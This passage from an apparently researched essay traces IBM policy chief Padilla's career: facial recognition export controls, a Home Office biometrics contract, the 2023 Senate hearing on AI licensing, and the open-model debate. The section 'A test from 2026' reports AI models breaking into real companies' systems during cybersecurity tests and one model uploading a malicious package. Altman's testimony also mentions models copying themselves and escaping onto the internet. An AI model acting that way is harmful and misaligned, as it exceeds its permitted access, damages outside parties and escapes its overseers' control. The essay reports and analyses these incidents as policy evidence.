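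The limit on computing was probably the most useful of these against China. Chinese companies such as Hikvision, SenseTime and Megvii, all three already blacklisted by Washington, made their own cameras or algorithms, but Chinese developers still relied heavily on American-designed processors. Controls on cameras were weaker because buyers could get an equivalent elsewhere, as Padilla had argued to Congress in 2007 with his Chinese thermal camera. The database measure would have been hard to enforce because there is no shipment to stop when someone abroad downloads pictures from a public website.

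The Commerce Department sorts countries into groups to decide which exports of police equipment need a license. IBM also wanted these groups to reflect each country's recent human rights record, though it named no governments. It wanted the United States to act with its allies, for example through the Wassenaar Arrangement, so that a repressive government could not buy the same technology elsewhere. That was sensible, but Wassenaar works by consensus. IBM later cited this limitation in advice to the EU-US Trade and Technology Council and recommended separate arrangements with countries such as Britain, Japan, Australia and Canada.

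IBM had left the facial recognition business three months earlier, so controls on that software would have mainly affected its competitors. The limit on large computers would also have affected IBM, which sold them.

### The Home Office contract

On 28 June 2023, while Padilla still ran government affairs, IBM signed a contract with the British Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and immigration, to provide a platform for matching fingerprints and faces. The award notice (Home Office, 2023) sets out five stages. The early ones deal with fingerprints, the middle ones add immigration and passport photographs, and the last is facial matching for law enforcement. The contract runs for five years and can continue for three more. The ministry first put its value at £65.7 million, then corrected this four days later to £54.7 million before tax (Home Office, 2023).

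Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* reported the contract as a return to the market IBM had left. The platform would compare a person's photograph with a database, a process called one-to-many matching. According to CRN India's *IBM calls for limiting export of facial recognition software*, IBM's 2020 letter to the Commerce Department called this the type "most likely to be used for mass surveillance". Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International told Wilding that no use of one-to-many facial recognition was compatible with human rights law. Amazon and Microsoft had suspended sales to American police days after IBM's announcement, and those bans were still in place.

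An IBM spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, denied that the platform conflicted with the 2020 commitments. He said that IBM no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition and that the platform was not for mass surveillance. It would help police and immigration officers identify suspects from stored fingerprints and photographs, and it could not accept video, which a system would normally need to find faces in a crowd.

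The limit IBM set in 2020 covered one-to-many matching, with or without video. The point about video is still a good one, because looking up a suspect's photograph is much less intrusive than scanning everyone in a street. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* pointed out that IBM never defined "general purpose", which gives the company more freedom to interpret the term. IBM also may not be supplying the face-matching algorithm. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the algorithm intended for Britain's new national facial matching service comes from another company, Idemia.

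The contract is more consistent with IBM's export proposal than with its exit from facial recognition. IBM had asked for the strictest controls on exports to countries with a history of abuses, and few people would have ranked Britain high among them. But people who had read about a "sunset of facial recognition products" could reasonably have expected IBM not to build a national face-matching system.

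### What the Commerce Department did

Within weeks, in October 2020, the department made a smaller change, extending its human rights review beyond crime-control items, such as police equipment, to items that needed a license for any other reason. This had little effect on facial recognition because most of those products still needed no license.

The bureau took almost four years to publish a specific proposal, which appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 29 July 2024, the month after Padilla announced his retirement. It would have added facial recognition systems and software to the control list and required a license to send them to most countries. It would have exempted products that only check whether someone may open a phone, a car or a building, which is close to the distinction IBM had asked for.

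The bureau also proposed requiring exporters to get a license before selling anything on the control list to police forces, prisons and other security bodies in countries under a US arms embargo, and in a few others that the US embargoes or considers sponsors of terrorism. Officials would generally have refused sales that carried an unacceptable risk of abuse. Fire, ambulance and rescue services would not have counted as security bodies. The bureau expected fewer than 200 license applications under the whole rule.

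It is hard to tell how much of this came from IBM, because the bureau considered 22 comments on its 2020 notice and didn't credit ideas to particular companies. Eleven of the comments favored controls on uses and users over controls on listed products, arguing that such products are widely available and that lists soon go out of date. IBM had asked for both kinds, and the bureau proposed both. The bureau left out IBM's ideas about image databases and new country groups, and did not cover ordinary high-resolution cameras. It also described the product controls as "unilateral", so the agreement with allies was missing.

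The proposed control list entry was also broader than the bureau's stated aim of controlling systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning. It covered "facial recognition systems" in general, apart from the exemptions. The University of California supported the proposal in *UC Comments in Response to 2024-16498* but endorsed calls for a more specific definition.

The facial recognition rule was at the last stage before adoption at the end of 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). The Trump administration's first list of planned rules dropped it but kept a companion rule on military and intelligence buyers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg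 reported in 2025 that the department had withdrawn a proposal on crime-control items, but this was probably a separate proposal that the bureau had been preparing at the same time. The firm's 2026 summary does not list the facial recognition rule among the pending, long-term, completed or withdrawn rules.

The department seems to have dropped it without an announcement. That would fit Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), which describes a bureau that was relatively inactive from the start of 2025 and retreated from some proposed restrictions.

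The main restriction still in force is the Entity List, to which the bureau had added 103 organizations on human rights grounds by July 2024. But in most countries, a police force that is not on the list can buy American facial recognition software without a license.

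## Licensing, open models and his retirement, 2021 to 2026

In its 2020 plan for regulating AI, IBM assumed that each system had a known purpose, such as recommending mortgages. That became harder to assume after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The model behind it could draft a loan refusal, a school essay or a piece of malicious code, and OpenAI could not know which a user would ask for. Some people concluded that governments should regulate the model itself, but IBM thought they should keep regulating uses.

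### The wrench and the license

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard both views on 16 May 2023. Padilla ran IBM's government affairs at the time, but the company's witness was Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer. Her written statement, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (2023), compared AI to a wrench that a mechanic can use on a desk or an airplane. The rules for airplanes are much stricter, but they are not mainly about wrenches.

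Montgomery therefore asked Congress for precision regulation, with much the same impact assessments and bias tests for high-risk uses as in IBM's 2020 plan. A chatbot that recommends restaurants would need little oversight. She said that regulating AI apart from its applications would be "a serious error". She also rejected the six-month pause in training the most powerful models that an open letter had called for that March, arguing that "these systems are within our control today".

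She also wanted Congress to make developers disclose technical information about how they built a model, how well it performs and what data they trained it on. This proposal did not fit the wrench comparison, because it would put a duty on the wrench maker regardless of how the customer used the wrench.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified at the same hearing and proposed that developers need a license from a new government agency to build or release AI models above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke licenses and would test models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping onto the internet. Outside experts would check that developers met the standards. Altman said he did not want to burden smaller companies or open-source projects.

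The two proposals differ on where the danger comes from. Montgomery's treats AI like a wrench, which is harmless until somebody uses it. Altman's depends on the possibility that a sufficiently capable model could do serious damage before anyone has chosen a use for it, or in a use that nobody chose. In 2023 this was mostly a prediction, and Montgomery's statement did not really address it.

That September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework that included licenses for advanced general-purpose models. Congress did not enact it.

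### IBM's reasons against licensing

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, set out the company's objections in an article carried by IT-Online, a South African technology site. He wrote that a licensing regime would raise costs, slow innovation and "cement the market power of a few players". A license application takes lawyers, testing and time. A university group that wants to publish a model for free cannot spread that cost over hundreds of millions of users, as a large company can.

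This is true of almost any license. One answer is Altman's threshold, which would exempt small developers below it, but a fixed threshold would cover more small developers as computing got cheaper. The computer-speed limit that Padilla defended in 2007 had the same problem.

Krishna also compared AI to computer chips, writing that the United States has never licensed the invention of new chips and instead regulates when, where and how people use them. He was right about invention, but export controls also depend on how powerful a chip is. The computer-speed limit worked this way, and in October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the fastest AI chips to China even when the buyer was civilian. If chips are the precedent, anyone may build a powerful model but may not publish it for download, because that makes it available to customers everywhere.

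Krishna wanted the companies that create and deploy AI to be liable for the harm they cause, and he cited Section 230 as a mistake that Congress should not repeat. Montgomery gave senators more detail in her written answers, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023). Altman had called for a new liability framework for AI, but she wrote that courts could settle most cases under existing common law. She also wrote that federal rules should override state laws on the same subjects, and that agencies should enforce them, without a right for individuals to sue.

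Under this plan, a rejected job applicant could still sue an employer for discrimination, but not for failing to do the required impact assessment. Only an agency could enforce that requirement, and only if it had enough staff and chose to act. Montgomery also wanted rules aimed at companies whose AI systems deal directly with people. As with the 2020 plan, these would often be IBM's customers.

### The AI Alliance and the charge of regulatory capture

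Licensing is especially hard to apply to open models, because anyone can download their weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) and nobody can recall the copies. If a company keeps its weights to itself, a licensing agency could order it to correct a model, cut off a user or withdraw the model.

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023 to promote open development. Its members included Dell, Sony, the chipmakers AMD and Intel, and several universities and start-ups. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic already had their own group, the Frontier Model Forum.

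Padilla told O'Brien (2023), in *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*, that raising fears about open-source innovation was "a classic regulatory capture approach", in which established companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. He said this had been "the Microsoft model for decades", because Microsoft had always opposed open-source programs that could compete with Windows or Office. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had made a similar accusation that fall against OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

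The history is partly right. Microsoft's chief executive called the open-source operating system Linux a cancer in 2001, but the company had since joined the Linux Foundation and bought GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software. The comparison also leaves out a difference between programs and models. When someone finds a flaw in Linux, its maintainers publish a correction and most users want to install it. Someone who has stripped a model's safeguards to misuse it will not want the corrected version.

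O'Brien also reported the case against open release. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had admitted to commercial incentives against open source. He also worried that an AI system could eventually become too powerful to give to everyone, and imagined one that had learned to start its own biological laboratory. David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, worried that people could use existing models to spread disinformation before elections. He cited the film *Oppenheimer* as a reminder that scientists sometimes have reason not to share everything. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a critic of Meta's social media business, called it irresponsible to release such models to the public without guardrails in place.

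Padilla's charge fits OpenAI and Microsoft better than it fits Harris, an academic, or Carlton, who worked for an advocacy group, because neither Harris nor Carlton had a closed model to protect. IBM had a commercial interest too, opposite to OpenAI's. It had backed Linux since the 1990s, and in 2019 it paid $34 billion for Red Hat, which sells support for open-source software. IBM earns money by helping businesses run AI, so it benefits when the models themselves are cheap and easy to swap.

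Krishna has since made the commercial case for open models himself. According to *Les modèles d'IA ouvert sont aussi performants à 90 %*, an article on the French site Developpez, he put their cost at 10 to 25 percent of the leading models' cost per token, the small unit of text that a model processes. In November 2026 he said open models could handle 80 percent of all tokens within three to five years, according to EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens* (2026).

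Whatever its motives, IBM has a good point about the cost of licenses to small developers. It also has a good point about scrutiny, since outside researchers can examine an open model far more thoroughly than one they can reach only through a company's website. But a developer cannot take back a release or stop others from removing the safeguards. Harris's example is weaker, because people can also produce disinformation with closed models. Carlton objected only if guardrails were lacking, which is more an argument for rules than against openness. Sutskever's laboratory was hypothetical, but if a model ever did have such abilities, discovering them after release would be too late.

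The US government at first took no side on open models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the Commerce Department until July 2024 to study them. The department then recommended monitoring the risks but not restricting the models for the time being, which was close to what IBM wanted.

### A test from 2026

Events in 2026 provided a test case for use-based rules that Padilla's critics could not have put to him in 2023. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta's and Google's models also entered real companies' systems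 during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

No bank, employer or police force was using these models at the time, so the rules Montgomery asked for, which take effect when a company deploys AI for a risky purpose, would not have applied. Existing law would also be hard to apply, because hacking laws are mostly aimed at people who break in on purpose, and the testers believed they had sealed the models off.

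IBM could reply that testing a model's hacking skills is itself a high-risk use, so Congress could require developers to isolate such tests properly. That is reasonable, but it would impose duties on developers because of what their models can do, before any customer is involved. European lawyers are already arguing about a similar gap. Some think the EU AI Act's research exemption covers tests like these, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

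The incidents do not clearly support licensing, however. A license required only for release would have come too late, and one required for building a model would have helped only if it set conditions for testing and someone enforced them. Restrictions on open models would not have affected the Claude cases, since Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights.

### Retirement and Brunswick

Padilla announced his retirement from IBM in June 2024, and Axios published an exit interview with him on 28 August. He said he was generally optimistic about technology regulation. Few people had seen the need for "global consistency of regulation" when he started at IBM, he said, but governments now recognized that semiconductors, quantum computing and AI required much more cooperation. He added that this did not mean global regulation.

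The example he gave in the interview suggested the opposite. Earlier that year a prominent Japanese politician had asked him why the Biden administration was not supporting digital trade, and complained that Japan had taken the lead but could not get American support. In October 2023 the United States had stopped backing rules on the free movement of data in World Trade Organization talks. Padilla had promoted such rules since the Pacific trade negotiations.

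When Axios asked what he would have done differently, Padilla said he would have done more to break down barriers inside IBM and to win his staff more resources and freedom for their advocacy. "I sometimes didn't win those internal battles," he said. He did not say which battles he meant, so the remark doesn't show whether he disagreed with any of IBM's positions.

He then became a senior advisor at Brunswick and returned to trade, the subject he had started with. In March 2025 he discussed President Trump's tariffs in Brunswick Review's *What’s the End Game?* and advised companies to pay more attention to what the president did than to what he said. He said they should stockpile, look for other suppliers and keep asking for exceptions, but put off major decisions about new American factories. He also suggested that they announce their investments in the United States, including ones already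 made, because the White House valued such announcements.

Trump was due to announce more tariffs on 2 April. Padilla hoped for threats that would lead to negotiations, and feared a universal tariff of roughly 25 to 30 percent. The result fell between the two. Trump imposed 10 percent on nearly all countries and higher rates on many of them, then paused most of the higher rates a week later to negotiate.

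Padilla does not discuss AI policy in that interview, and he seems to have said little about it in public since leaving IBM. (Alex Padilla, the California Democrat who speaks on AI in the Senate, is a different person.) A 2026 biography lists technology policy, along with trade and tax, among the subjects on which he advises Brunswick clients.

Online profiles give Padilla's old title at IBM to two people. One of them, Christina Montgomery, held it only in an acting capacity, according to *Christina Montgomery*, a profile from NACD, an association of company directors. Bloomberg Law's *GM Hires IBM’s Top AI Governance Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits* (2025) reported that she left for General Motors in May 2025. The Org's *Christina Montgomery* still lists her in the post, so it is out of date.

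The permanent successor is Mike Harney. The Conference Board's *Mike Harney* does not give his starting date, so he may have taken over before or after Montgomery left the company. Harney's career looks similar to Padilla's, but on the Democratic side. He was an assistant US trade representative under President Obama and chief of staff at the Commerce Department from 2021 to 2023, and then worked for CLEAR, which checks people's identities using biometrics.

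### IBM's position since he left

IBM still supports open models, but its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, now talks much less about the new rules the company once requested. Around the time Padilla retired, IBM's *Government and Regulatory Affairs*, the department's policy agenda, called for regular audits of algorithms and public reporting on their effects. When a reporter asked Krishna in October 2025 which AI regulations the federal government should impose, he named no new ones. He said that laws on mail fraud and consumer protection could already apply to people who deliberately misuse AI (Axios, *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy*, 2025).

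Krishna did say he wanted federal legislation, and he regretted that Senator Ted Cruz's attempt to suspend state AI laws had failed. Montgomery had also wanted federal law to override state laws, but in 2023 she offered impact assessments and disclosure duties in return. If Congress suspended the state laws and added nothing, companies would have fewer rules. The interview was condensed, so Krishna may still support those duties, but he did not bring them up when asked directly.

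He has also become more willing to let the government examine models themselves. In a 2026 Fox Business interview, *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, he repeated that regulators should look at how AI is used, as banking regulators do. But he accepted national security reviews of AI models, as long as officials decided within days or weeks and did not build a "bloated bureaucracy".

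On 2 June 2026 Arvind Krishna welcomed President Trump's executive order on AI and cybersecurity in *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order* (Krishna, 2026). The order does not compel companies to share details of their latest models, according to a summary by AInauten News. The next day Krishna told an Axios event that he favored "light guardrails" that would let the government step in when it had some evidence that something might be too dangerous, according to CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI regulation*.

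This is still far from licensing, because developers would not need permission by default. But a government that can review a model and stop it on evidence of danger is regulating the model itself, however customers plan to use it. That is incompatible with the wrench comparison. Krishna's version is arguably better than the one IBM took to the Senate, because it covers the kind of danger that appeared in the tests that summer.

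IBM has consistently supported open models, and its old opponents have moved toward its position. On 24 July 2026, IBM was one of 25 organizations that signed Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort. Less than three years earlier, Padilla had used Microsoft as his example of a company that fought open source. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, including OpenAI, which had joined late, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for rules rather than bans, according to Business Today's *US China AI race puts open models in spotlight* (2026).

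The signatories were also more candid about safety than Padilla had been. They wrote that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They responded that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. This argument works fairly well for cyberattacks, where a defender can use a model to find and fix a flaw first. It would work less well for Sutskever's biological laboratory, because protecting people against a new disease takes longer than patching software.

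In November 2026 Krishna told IANS that Europe was the only place that regulated AI so heavily that innovation became difficult, and he praised India for its restraint (*India ready to play a bigger role on global AI stage*, 2026). He did not say which European rules he meant. The EU's AI Act places some duties on the developers of general-purpose models, which IBM had argued against. But most of the act sorts uses of AI by risk and puts the strictest requirements on the riskiest, as IBM had been asking governments to do since 2020.
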